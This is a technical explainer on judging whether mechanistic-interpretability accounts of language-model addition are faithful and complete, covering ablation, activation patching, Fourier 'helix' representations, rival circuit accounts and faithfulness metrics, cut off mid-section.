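# How to judge whether an explanation of language-model addition is faithful and complete

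## How language models add, and the explanations on offer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Given "36+59=", a capable model puts most of its probability on "95". The model learned to add while being trained to predict text, without anyone programming an addition routine into it, and whatever does the adding is somewhere among its billions of numerical weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations behind a network's outputs, often return to addition because it is among the easiest abilities to study. Anyone can check the answers, and a computer can generate every sum in a given range.

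Researchers have not settled on one explanation of how language models add. The proposed explanations range from a large collection of small numerical rules to the rotation of numbers on circles, and each has experiments behind it. Someone who wants to rely on one of them needs to know whether it is faithful, meaning that the parts it names reproduce the model's behaviour by themselves, and whether it is complete, meaning that it includes everything the model uses for the task. An explanation can be faithful without being complete. If a model has two redundant ways of adding and an explanation covers only one, the parts it names may still reproduce every answer.

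Most of the accounts concern a single forward pass, in which the model processes the text once and outputs one token, without writing out any intermediate steps.

### The path from prompt to answer

A model handles text as tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has a token for each whole number from 0 to 999, so "36+59=" is four tokens (36, +, 59 and =) and the answer, 95, is one. The model therefore has to compute the whole sum by the end of one pass, whereas a model that writes one digit at a time can compute the remaining digits in later passes.

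Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and the layers add to that vector one after another. The running total at a token's position is the residual stream. In the notation that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the stream after layer ℓ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

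where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention output has gone in. (The formula omits a rescaling step that real models apply.) Over all the layers, the final vector is the starting vector plus the output of every attention block and every MLP. This additive form is what makes the research practical, since an experimenter can take out one term, or swap it, and watch the answer. The terms are not independent, though. Each block computes its output from the current stream, so removing an early term also changes the later ones.

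Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. The model produces its answer at the last position, the "=" token, where the vector initially contains no information about 36 or 59, so attention heads must bring it there. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that very few heads in Llama 3 8B matter for this, and that each copies information from one position, an operand or the operator, to the last.

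The feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, work on one position at a time. A block in Llama 3 8B contains about 14,000 MLP neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream, and then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that activation, back into the stream:

$$\text{MLP output} = \sum_n (\text{activation of neuron } n) \times (\text{output vector of neuron } n)$$

After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the "=" position with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. A neuron whose output vector points towards the stored vector for 95 therefore raises the logit of 95 whenever it fires.

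For models that produce the sum as one token, there is little dispute that attention heads carry the operands to the end of the prompt and that MLPs in the middle and later layers raise the answer's logit. The parts of the model credited with doing the task in a given explanation are called that explanation's circuit. The disagreement is mostly about how the model combines the two operands into a sum once they reach the last position.

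### Ablation and patching on one pair of sums

Nearly all the evidence comes from interfering with a model while it runs. Ablation replaces the activity of one part with something else to see what the model loses. For example, a researcher can take an attention head at the "=" position of "36+59=" and set its output to zero, to its average over many arithmetic prompts, or to its value on another prompt, then let the rest of the forward pass run as usual. If the logit of 95 falls, the head probably contributed to the answer.

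The choice of replacement affects the result. The head may never output zero in normal use, so setting it to zero can disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to addition. The average keeps what all the prompts have in common, such as the expectation that a number comes next, and removes what distinguishes 36+59 from other sums. A value from another prompt is realistic, but it brings in information about the wrong sum and can push the model towards a wrong answer.

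In activation patching, that foreign information is the point. The researcher runs the model on "21+17=" and stores the activity of every part, then runs it on "36+59=" and overwrites one part's activity with the stored value. Without the change the model answers 95. If the patched run drifts towards 38, the part carried information that matters for the answer. Nikankin and colleagues score the drift as

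$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{q_{38}}{p_{38}} + \frac{p_{95}}{q_{95}}\right) - 1$$

where p is an answer's probability before the patch and q is its probability afterwards. E is zero if the patch changes neither probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that the patch lowers the probability of 95 from 0.90 to 0.60 and raises that of 38 from 0.001 to 0.011. The first ratio is 11, the second is 1.5, and E is 5.25. Nearly all of that comes from a token that the model still almost never outputs. A high score marks a part as worth studying, which is a good deal weaker than showing that the part determines the answer.

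Patching also works in the restoring direction. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, run the model on a sum with a different first operand, say 21+59, and put back one piece of activity from the original 36+59. They then measure how far the logit of 95 recovers:

$$LD = \mathrm{logit}_{\text{patched}}(95) - \mathrm{logit}_{\text{corrupted}}(95)$$

The choice of prompt pair limits what a patch can reveal. If a head carries only the first operand, patching it from 21+17 into 36+59 should make the model answer 21+59, which is 80. A researcher who records only the probabilities of 95 and 38 would see the probability of 95 fall but would not see that the answer had changed to 80.

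### Numbers as positions on circles

Several explanations build on the finding that models store numbers partly as angles. A Fourier feature is a pair of directions in the residual stream along which a number a has the coordinates cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T). As a increases, the point with these coordinates moves around a circle and returns to its start after T steps, where T is the period. On a circle of period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a point, so the position on the circle gives a number's last digit.

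*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article from the interpretability research company Goodfire, uses 17 as its example. The positions are remainders, which determine the angles.

| Period | Position of 17 | Angle of 17 | Gap between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | 72° |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | 36° |
| 100 | 17 | 61.2° | 3.6° |

In principle, the period-100 circle is enough to distinguish all the numbers from 0 to 99. But consecutive numbers such as 16 and 17 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a little imprecision would blur them. On the period-2 circle, 17 is directly opposite both 16 and 18. The small circles can't separate some numbers that are further apart. For example, 17 and 27 fall at the same point on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10. Goodfire suggests that the model probably keeps the small circles because the large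 one is imprecise, but treats the question as open. An earlier paper, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, describes similar roles, in which long periods give the approximate size of the answer and short periods give remainders, such as whether it is odd or even.

Kantamneni and Tegmark combine the circles with a straight line. In their formula the residual stream for a number a, just before layer ℓ, is

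$$h_a^\ell = C\,B(a)^T$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]$$

B(a) is a short list of numbers computed from a alone. C is a matrix that the researchers fit to the model's activity. Each column of C is a direction in the residual stream and corresponds to one entry of B(a). The structure is called a helix, even when it has more than one circle, because a line and a single circle together trace a corkscrew.

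With the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, B(a) has nine entries. For 17, the line entry is 17, and the cosine and sine pairs for the four circles are (−1, 0), (−0.81, 0.59), (−0.31, −0.95) and (0.48, 0.88). Only the line separates 17 from 117, because the two numbers coincide on every circle. The period-2 sine is zero for all whole numbers, so that "circle" is just two points, one for even numbers and one for odd. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the periods 2, 5 and 10 from peaks in a Fourier analysis of GPT-J, an older open model, on the numbers 0 to 360. They added 100 partly because it was also strong and partly because people count in tens, so the fourth circle is partly an assumption.

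The formula describes how a model stores a number, but not how the model uses it. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that Fourier structure is a universal feature of how language models represent numbers. Finding this structure in another model is therefore weak evidence for any particular account of how the model adds.

### The accounts

Nikankin and colleagues argue that language models do arithmetic with many simple heuristics rather than a single procedure. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on the four basic operations, using operands and results that are single-token numbers, roughly 0 to 1,000 in Llama 3. They describe "heuristic neurons", which are MLP neurons that fire on a simple numerical pattern and raise the logits of the matching answers. One neuron in Llama 3 8B fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, so it slightly raises the logit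 of the correct answer to 226−68, which is 158. No rule has to be precise, because the effects of many rules add up. For 36+59, the rules "result in the 90s", "result divisible by 5" and "result odd" would together leave only 95. Other neurons respond to one operand alone and often provide information for later layers without promoting any answer directly.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose the "Clock" algorithm to explain how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. In this account, the model stores each operand as a helix on its own token, attention heads move both helices to the last position, MLPs turn them into the helix of the sum, and later MLPs convert that helix into logits. The name comes from earlier work on small networks trained to add with a wrap-around, where adding two numbers amounts to adding two angles, as on a clock face. The component-by-component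 version covers only GPT-J, where the heads that move the operands lie mostly in layers 9 to 14, MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert it into logits.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) attribute addition to a much smaller part of the model. They place it in 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the MLP in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, acting at the last position. The neurons form clusters, each of which computes the sum for one period. Feucht and colleagues used operands from 1 to 100 and questions about months, weekdays and hours, and they argue that the model uses the same module for all of them. To find the month six months after August, for example, the model computes 8+6=14, and later layers turn 14 into February.

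Lindsey and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, adds, based on two-digit sums. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) summarise it as two pathways, one for the rough size of the result and one for its last digit. For 36+59, the first gives a value near 92 and the second gives a last digit of 5, which together identify 95. The explanation is built from features of a replacement network, not the model's own neurons. Researchers train this network to imitate the model's MLPs in a more readable form, so any flaw in the imitation carries over to the explanation.

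Baeumel and colleagues propose that separate groups of MLP neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B on additions and subtractions of three-digit numbers. The Llama and OLMo models output a three-digit number as one token, so the output format doesn't force them to treat the digits separately. Baeumel and colleagues built their main datasets without carries to keep the digits independent, and their account leaves carrying to some other mechanism in the network.

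A line of work on small networks trained only for arithmetic focuses mainly on carries. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) described a one-layer network that computes each digit just before outputting it. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) split the task into adding digits and carrying the one, and compared small networks with fine-tuned models of 7 billion parameters. In the fullest study, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), Quirke, Neo and Barez trained 46 small networks on problems of 5 to 15 digits.

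In their algorithm, a pair of digits that sums to 10 or more always yields a carry, a pair that sums to 8 or less never does, and a pair that sums to 9 does only if the column to its right yields one. In 555+448, the hundreds and the tens both sum to 9, so the first digit of the answer is uncertain until the units, 5+8, produce a carry that passes through both columns and makes the answer 1003.

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, carries when adding three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer digit by digit from the left. According to the paper, it estimates each carry as a continuous quantity, with some noise, and then rounds it down. In the shorter sum 123+392+136, for example, the columns to the right of the hundreds total 14 and 11, so the continuous carry is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. This rounds down to 1, and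 the hundreds digit is 1+3+1+1 = 6.

### What a testable claim has to state

These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, because they are often about different things. Before testing one, it helps to specify the model, the operands, the form of the prompt, the token position, and the kind of thing the claim is about, such as neurons. "Language models add with circles" is too vague to be proved wrong. "In Llama 3.1 8B, on prompts of the form a+b= with operands from 1 to 100, these 28 neurons in layer 18 compute the sum at the last token" is a better claim because evidence could contradict it in many ways.

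The choice of operand range can remove carrying, the hard part of addition, from the task. Evidence from sums without carries does not by itself show how a model computes 36+59, where 6+9 produces a carry. The form of the prompt also matters. Baeumel and colleagues put a solved sum before each problem, whereas Nikankin and colleagues left out such examples so that the circuit would not include parts that process them. Nikankin and colleagues also kept only prompts that the model answers correctly, so their account mainly explains how the model succeeds.

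| Account | Form of prompt | Token position | What it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic neurons | Four tokens, no examples | Last | Neurons and the rule each one follows |
| Helix and Clock | A sum ending in "=" | Operands and last | A representation and an algorithm |
| Shared addition module | A sum, or a question about months, weekdays or hours | Last | Neurons, a representation and an algorithm |
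| Rough size and last digit | A sum after the word "calc:" | Last | Features and the routes between them |
| Separate digit groups | One solved sum, then the problem | Last | Groups of neurons |
| Carry algorithm in small networks | Numbers as separate digit tokens | Several, in question and answer | An algorithm and the parts that carry it out |
| Continuous carry | Three ten-digit numbers | Each answer digit | A representation and its noise |

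The evidence that would count against an account depends on its entry in the last column. A list of parts is undermined if those parts cannot produce the answers, a representation if editing it doesn't change the answer, and an algorithm if its intermediate results never appear in the network. Because these are different kinds of claim, two accounts can both be right. For example, a neuron that fires when the result is divisible by 5 can be described as a heuristic neuron or as part of a period-5 circle. Baeumel and colleagues also suggest that some heuristic neurons are fragments of the digit groups in their own account.

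Barez and colleagues propose evaluating mechanistic claims in general on five dimensions: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. They define attribution faithfulness as agreement between a method's importance scores and the measured effects of interventions. Work on addition usually uses "faithfulness" more narrowly, to mean how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Explanations of addition can also be held to some stricter standards, because every wrong answer is easy to spot and several rival accounts exist for the same few models. The criteria below run from the most basic to the most demanding, because explaining how a circuit computes a sum is of little use if the circuit cannot produce that sum.

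1. The named parts reproduce the model's answers. The keep-only test ablates everything outside the circuit and measures what survives.
2. Nothing important is missing. The knockout test ablates the circuit and leaves the rest; if the model can still add, the account is incomplete.
3. The account explains the computing step, in which two numbers become their sum.
4. Edits produce the predicted answer. In steering, a researcher changes internal activity towards a chosen value and checks whether the matching answer follows.
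5. Someone who knows the account can predict which sums the model gets wrong, and ideally which wrong answers it gives.
6. The account holds for other models, number ranges and ways of asking.
7. It does better than rival accounts that pass the same tests.

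## Testing whether the named parts reproduce the model's answers

The keep-only test switches off every part of the model that an explanation leaves out and checks whether what remains can still add. If it can't, the explanation has missed something the model needs. A pass is harder to interpret because the score depends on how the researchers switch parts off, which parts they leave running by default, and which sums they test.

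### Running the test

Nikankin and colleagues ran the test on Llama 3 8B in four steps.

1. Choose the prompts. Operands ran from 0 to 300, with one of the four operators between them. The researchers kept only prompts that have a single-token answer and that the model gets right. For each operator they used 100 prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to score it.
2. Compute average activations. For every attention head and MLP, at each token position, they averaged the output over all arithmetic prompts in the range, including those the model gets wrong.
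3. Ablate everything outside the circuit. On each scoring prompt, they replaced the output of every part outside the circuit with its average and let the rest of the forward pass run.
4. Score the result. They divided the logit of the correct answer by the largest logit of any token. This ratio, NL, is 1 when the correct answer comes out on top.

The average weights all four operators equally, so an ablated part carries no information about whether the prompt is an addition or a division. The circuit therefore has to carry the operator as well as the two operands. If the researchers had averaged over additions alone, the ablated parts would have supplied the operator.

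The faithfulness of a circuit is then

$$F = \frac{NL(\text{circuit}) - NL(\text{nothing})}{NL(\text{model}) - NL(\text{nothing})}$$

NL(nothing) comes from a run in which every part has its average value, and NL(model) comes from a run without ablation. Because the model answers all the chosen prompts correctly, NL(model) is always 1. An F of 0 means the circuit scores no better than the averages, and an F of 1 means it recovers the model's full score.

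Nikankin and colleagues report that one circuit used for all four operations has an average F of 0.96 across them. When they fitted a separate circuit to each operation, addition reached 0.97 with six attention heads, while multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 0.90. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads, so nearly all of them can be replaced by averages without much harm to addition. But these circuits include every MLP in full, so they don't show which MLP neurons addition needs.

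In a second version of the test, the researchers kept only the 200 neurons with the largest effects in each of the middle and later layers (layer 16 onward), roughly 1.5 per cent of each layer, and replaced the others with their averages. Faithfulness stayed high. The earlier MLPs were left whole, but in a further run the researchers also cut the first MLP to about 1 per cent of its neurons with little loss. This is good evidence that a small share of the later neurons is enough. It does not test the researchers' proposed rules for what those neurons compute, because the neurons keep their real activity whether or not the rules are correct.

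### What a score of 0.96 can hide

Suppose that only the circuit is running on "36+59=", and that 95 gets a logit of 24.5 while 85 gets 25, the highest of any token. NL(circuit) is 24.5/25 = 0.98. If NL(nothing) is 0.5, then

$$F = \frac{0.98 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.96$$

The score looks excellent, yet the answer is wrong. The circuit makes 85 about 1.6 times as probable as 95.

Averaging over prompts doesn't solve this. If the same thing happens on all 100 scoring prompts, F is 0.96 and accuracy is zero. If instead the circuit gets 96 prompts right and does no better than the averages on the other four, F is still 0.96, but accuracy is 96 per cent. Nikankin and colleagues call NL a proxy for accuracy and conclude that the circuit accounts for 96 per cent of the model's performance, but that conclusion is justified only if the circuit's results look like the second case.

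Dividing logits also has an odd side effect. Adding 25 to every logit changes none of the probabilities, but it moves NL(circuit) in the example from 0.98 to 0.99. (F changes less, because NL(nothing) moves too.)

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that ablating some neurons in GPT-J raised the average logit of the correct answer but made the model less accurate. They suspect that the ablation greatly boosts the correct answer on some prompts and not at all on others, but they did not investigate this. They chose their neurons by accuracy rather than by logit.

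Accuracy has its own blind spot, since it ignores everything below the top answer. One way to compare the whole output is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$D = \sum_t P_{\text{model}}(t)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{model}}(t)}{P_{\text{circuit}}(t)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens t. Say the full model gives 95 a probability of 0.90 and gives 85 and 105 a probability of 0.05 each, while the circuit gives them 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35. Both answer 95, so accuracy is perfect and F is 1. D is about 0.27, mainly because the circuit gives 95 less probability than the model does and 105 more. On a harder addition problem, that difference could lead the circuit to make a mistake that the model would not make.

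A report on a keep-only test should give the logit score, the accuracy and the divergence together. The logit score shows partial damage that leaves the answer unchanged, the accuracy most directly measures whether the circuit can add, and the divergence shows whether the circuit behaves like the full model or only gets the sums right. Reporting the spread across prompts as well as the averages also helps.

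### Parts that stay on by default

Some keep-only tests remove very little. Feucht and colleagues kept the 28 neurons of their addition module and set the rest of the layer-18 MLP to zero, but left every attention head and the other 31 MLPs running. Llama 3.1 8B got 86 per cent of additions right, compared with 95 per cent when intact. It failed mostly on larger numbers, and the researchers think they may have missed neurons with longer periods. The right comparison for the 86 per cent is the model's accuracy with the entire layer-18 MLP set to zero, because a model can sometimes do without one layer.

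Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, apply the formula for F to three Llama 3 models, using neurons that sums, word problems and code have in common. They leave all attention heads and all MLPs before layer 16 intact, but they take NL(nothing) from a model in which everything is ablated, heads and early layers included. Part of the resulting score belongs to the parts that nobody switched off. To see how much this can matter, suppose that averaging every late neuron, and nothing else, gives an NL of 0.9. A circuit with an NL of 0.98 scores 0.96 against the fully ablated model (NL 0.5). Against the model that has lost only its late neurons, it scores

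$$\frac{0.98 - 0.9}{1 - 0.9} = 0.8$$

Only the second figure is evidence about the neurons. The neuron-level test by Nikankin and colleagues needs the same correction, because it leaves most of the early MLPs intact.

| Test | What stays on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues, heads | 6 heads, all MLPs | F = 0.97 for addition |
| Nikankin and colleagues, neurons | Circuit heads, early MLPs, 200 neurons in each later layer | High F |
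| Feucht and colleagues | 28 neurons of layer 18, everything in other layers | 86% correct, against 95% |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J | All heads, about 1% of MLP neurons | 80% of prompts correct |

### Replacing the activity with the account's own formula

If an account specifies what each neuron computes, researchers can test it more strictly by replacing each neuron's real activity with the value the account predicts. If the account is right, the model's answers should barely change.

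Kantamneni and Tegmark did this for GPT-J. They began with an ordinary keep-only test. GPT-J has more than 440,000 MLP neurons in the layers they examined, too many to patch one at a time, so they estimated each neuron's effect from gradients, a shortcut known as attribution patching. They kept the top 4,587, about 1 per cent, and set the rest to their averages. The model still completed 80 per cent of prompts correctly. (This is a different figure from GPT-J's own accuracy on all sums of numbers from 0 to 99, which happens to be 80.5 per cent. The patching experiments use only sums that GPT-J gets right.)

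Then they wrote down a formula for the input to each of those neurons, before the neuron's non-linear function acts on it:

$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t \in \{a,\,b,\,a+b\}} \left[ c_t\,t + \sum_{T \in \{2,5,10,100\}} c_{T,t} \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{T}(t - d_{T,t})\right) \right]$$

For each of the first operand, the second operand and their sum, the formula has one linear term and four waves, one for each period T. The constants c set the size of each term, and the constants d set where each wave peaks. Each neuron therefore has 27 constants, fitted to its behaviour on up to 10,000 addition problems.

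According to the formula, a neuron whose single large term is a wave of period 10 in a+b, peaking at d = 5, gets its strongest input when the sum ends in 5. For 36+59, the wave is at its maximum, cos(2π × (95 − 5)/10) = 1. It drops to 0.81 for 36+58 and reaches −1 for 36+54, where the sum ends in 0.

When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the real values with the fitted ones, keeping all other neurons at their averages, the model kept roughly 75 per cent of its performance with the real values. For example, if it answered 80 per cent of prompts correctly with the real values, it would answer about 60 per cent correctly with the fitted ones. This is a strong result for 27 constants per neuron, and far stronger evidence for the account than a list of important neurons would be, but it leaves a quarter of the performance unexplained. The formula fits the most influential neurons best, so some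 of the shortfall may come from small errors in many less influential ones.

The experiment supports the claim that these neurons read waves in a, b and a+b. It doesn't test how GPT-J produces anything that depends on a+b, because the researchers supply a+b as an input to the formula.

A similar test of the heuristic account could replace each neuron's activity with the output of its rule. This would probably lose more accuracy, because a neuron and its rule can disagree on many sums. Nikankin and colleagues assign a neuron to a rule when at least 60 per cent of the prompts on which it is most active fit that rule.

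### How the choice of ablation moves the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reviewed seven studies of language-model circuits and found that no two used the same ablation method. Among other things, the studies differed in how finely they divided the model, what values they substituted for the ablated parts, and which token positions they ablated.

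To see how much this matters, Miller and colleagues retested a well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The task is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the answer is Mary. The model's preference for Mary over John is the difference between the two names' logits, and the score is the percentage of that preference that remains when only the circuit is running. The original study reported a score of 87 per cent.

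| Change to the method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole parts | Substantially higher, in one version well over 100% |
| Use values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not only at specific ones | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the averages | Higher |
| Average the percentages instead of dividing the averages | Substantially higher |

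A score above 100 per cent means that the circuit favours Mary more strongly than the full model does, so something outside the circuit normally weakens that effect. Miller and colleagues also found that scores vary widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but is far off on many individual prompts.

The choice in the last row of the table, between dividing averages and averaging ratios, can reverse the verdict on a circuit. Suppose the model's logit for the correct answer is higher than its logit for an incorrect one by 10 on one sum and by 1 on another, and the circuit's differences are 8 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 5/5.5, or 91 per cent. Averaging the two percentages, 80 and 200, gives 140 per cent. Later papers still differ. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) divides averages, while *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) averages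 ratios, so their faithfulness scores aren't directly comparable.

More care would not remove all of these differences, because the replacement value helps to define the task. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny network compiled from a known program, in which one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same for every prompt of a given length, so replacing that connection's activity with activity from another prompt of the same length changes nothing, and the connection doesn't belong in the circuit. Replacing it with zeros destroys the positions, so under that test the connection does belong, and each circuit is correct for the kind of replacement used to find it.

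The same applies to addition, since replacing activations with their averages over arithmetic prompts preserves the information that a number comes next, and replacing them with zeros does not. Either choice is acceptable, but the first tests only whether the circuit adds given that information. Miller and colleagues advise researchers to describe the procedure exactly and decide which task they expect the circuit to perform.

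No replacement value is always the strictest. In the GPT-2 case, values from other prompts gave lower scores than averages did. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports nearly the opposite for models trained to have mostly zero weights: good scores were easier to get with activation patching, but the resulting circuits were less complete and less satisfying. The choice made no difference in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), which studies prompts whose worked examples give answers one too high, so that the model learns to add one to every sum. Ablating a set of attention heads returned the model to ordinary addition on every prompt, whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value computed for each prompt. An effect that large is unlikely to be an artefact of the method. It is worth repeating the test with at least two replacement values,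 as *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does for fixed sets of attention heads, because a verdict that changes with the value is a cause for concern.

The difference between parts and connections matters most for accounts that describe a route through the model. Keeping an attention head normally keeps its links to every later layer, including links the account doesn't mention. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured the effect of these extra links on a copying task in five small Pythia models. Circuits that kept every outgoing connection of the selected parts were up to 85 percentage points more accurate than circuits that kept only the selected connections. The keep-only tests of addition described above all keep whole heads or neurons, so they can show that those parts suffice but provide little support for a claim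 such as "the rough size and the last digit travel along separate paths".

### Scoring circuits of every size

A larger circuit usually scores better, and the whole model scores perfectly, so a faithfulness score means little without the size of the circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, deal with this by scoring circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them. They also separate two aims that researchers tend to mix up. One is to find the parts that help the model get the answer. The other is to find every part that affects the answer, including those that make it worse. Each aim has its own measure:

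$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a share k of the connections, and f is its faithfulness. The formula for f has the same form as the one for F, but uses the difference in logits between the correct answer and the answer to another prompt. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) should be high, and the circuit–model distance (CMD) should be zero. Suppose that one head in the model lowers this logit difference, and that a circuit without it reaches an f of 1.3. Omitting the head raises CPR, but it also adds 0.3 to the distance at that size, because the circuit does better than the model it is meant to explain. CMD is therefore the relevant measure for judging whether an explanation is faithful.

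The benchmark includes addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, in questions such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?". On Llama 3.1 8B, connections in random order give a CMD of 0.75. The best methods reach 0.00 to two decimal places, and methods that select whole parts instead of connections reach 0.18 at best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable contributions both worked particularly well in a competition built on the benchmark.

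These numbers can be misleading. A ranking would get a CMD of 0.75 if it recovered nothing until half the connections were in place and then improved in a straight line to 1. Very small circuits barely affect the CMD. If every circuit with 0.2 per cent of the connections or fewer failed completely, and every circuit with 0.5 per cent or more were perfect, the CMD would be about 0.003, which rounds to 0.00. An explanation that names a very small circuit therefore needs a faithfulness score measured at that circuit's size. The benchmark also grades methods for finding circuits, so a near-perfect CMD shows that researchers can rank connections in Llama 3.1 8B by their importance for arithmetic, but not that they know what those connections do.

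### Comparing the circuit with chance

Researchers can also test whether a circuit is more faithful than random ones, as Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) do in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They build 100 random circuits, adding random paths from input to output until each circuit reaches a chosen size, and count how often the proposed circuit is more faithful. The null hypothesis is that the proposed circuit is more faithful than a random one less than 90 per cent of the time. To reject it at the usual 5 per cent level, the proposed circuit must be more faithful in at least 96 of the 100 comparisons.

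Shi and colleagues also propose a much stricter test, which checks whether the circuit and the full model are equivalent. For each prompt, they record which of the two scores better on the task. If the two are equivalent, each should score better on about half the prompts, and they accept anything between 40 and 60 per cent. An addition circuit would fail if it got every sum right but always gave the correct answer a slightly lower logit than the full model did.

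They applied the tests to six published circuits, none of them for addition. The two that came from compiled programs passed the equivalence test, while all four that researchers had found in trained models failed it. Those four still clearly beat random circuits, and for two of them, including the one for John and Mary, this held even when the random circuits contained 90 per cent of the model. That result reflects the weakness of the random circuits as much as the quality of the published ones, because removing a random tenth of a model's connections can do a lot of damage. Random circuits of equal size are easy to beat. For the 200 neurons per layer, a fairer comparison would be with 200 other neurons from the same layer that also respond to numbers.

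Passing the equivalence test means only that the researchers found no difference, and with few enough prompts almost any circuit would pass. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their test misses a real difference. Beating random circuits does not show that a circuit needs all its connections. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from a published circuit for comparing years without making it less faithful. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* similarly notes that a significant result in its own test against chance does not establish that the selected parts are the smallest set or the only one, or that the researchers have interpreted them correctly.

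### Testing only on sums the model gets right

Nikankin and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark, and Naganna and colleagues all discard prompts that the model answers incorrectly. Mueller and colleagues do the same in the part of their benchmark for locating specific variables, such as the carried 1. The usual reason is to reduce noise and isolate the parts of the model responsible for correct answers.

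Testing a circuit only on additions the model gets right excludes more additions for some models than for others. With operands from 0 to 300, Llama 3 8B gets 97 per cent of additions right, so very few are excluded. Pythia-6.9B gets 30 per cent right and GPT-J gets 23 per cent, which means more than three quarters are excluded for GPT-J. If a circuit reproduced 96 per cent of GPT-J's remaining answers, its agreement with GPT-J over all the additions could be anywhere from 22 to 99 per cent, depending on how often it matched GPT-J on the excluded ones.

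Testing only the sums a model answers correctly also makes the sample unrepresentative. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B are all less accurate with larger operands, so this selection favours small numbers. A circuit could do well on the selected sums but lack mechanisms that the model uses, less successfully, on the others.

Testing only on prompts that GPT-J answers correctly also fails to separate faithfulness to the model from accuracy at arithmetic. If GPT-J answers 85 to a sum, a faithful circuit should also answer 85, even though 95 is correct. On prompts that GPT-J answers correctly, the faithful answer and the correct answer are always the same, so a calculator that always adds correctly would get a perfect score as an explanation of GPT-J.

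Researchers can score the circuit on the logit of the answer the model gives, whether or not it is correct, and report the results separately for correct and incorrect answers. If faithfulness is high on correct answers and low on errors, the explanation accounts for the model's correct answers, but something else is involved in its errors.

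## Testing whether anything has been left out

The keep-only test cannot detect a second, redundant way of adding. Suppose a model contains two modules, P and Q, that each compute 36+59 independently, and a later part, R, that outputs 95 if either module supplies it. An explanation that includes only P and R passes the test, because those two parts produce 95 without Q. But if a researcher removes P from the full model, it still outputs 95, although anyone relying on the explanation would have expected it to fail.

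### Removing the same parts from the circuit and the model

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, turned this idea into a general test. Theirs was the original study of the John-and-Mary circuit in GPT-2. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and S any measure of performance, such as accuracy or an average difference in logits. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score should be small:

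$$\text{incompleteness}(K) = \left|\,S(C \setminus K) - S(M \setminus K)\,\right|$$

The first term is the circuit's performance after K is removed, and the second is the full model's performance after the same removal. For the circuit made up of P and R, the accuracies on 36+59 are as follows.

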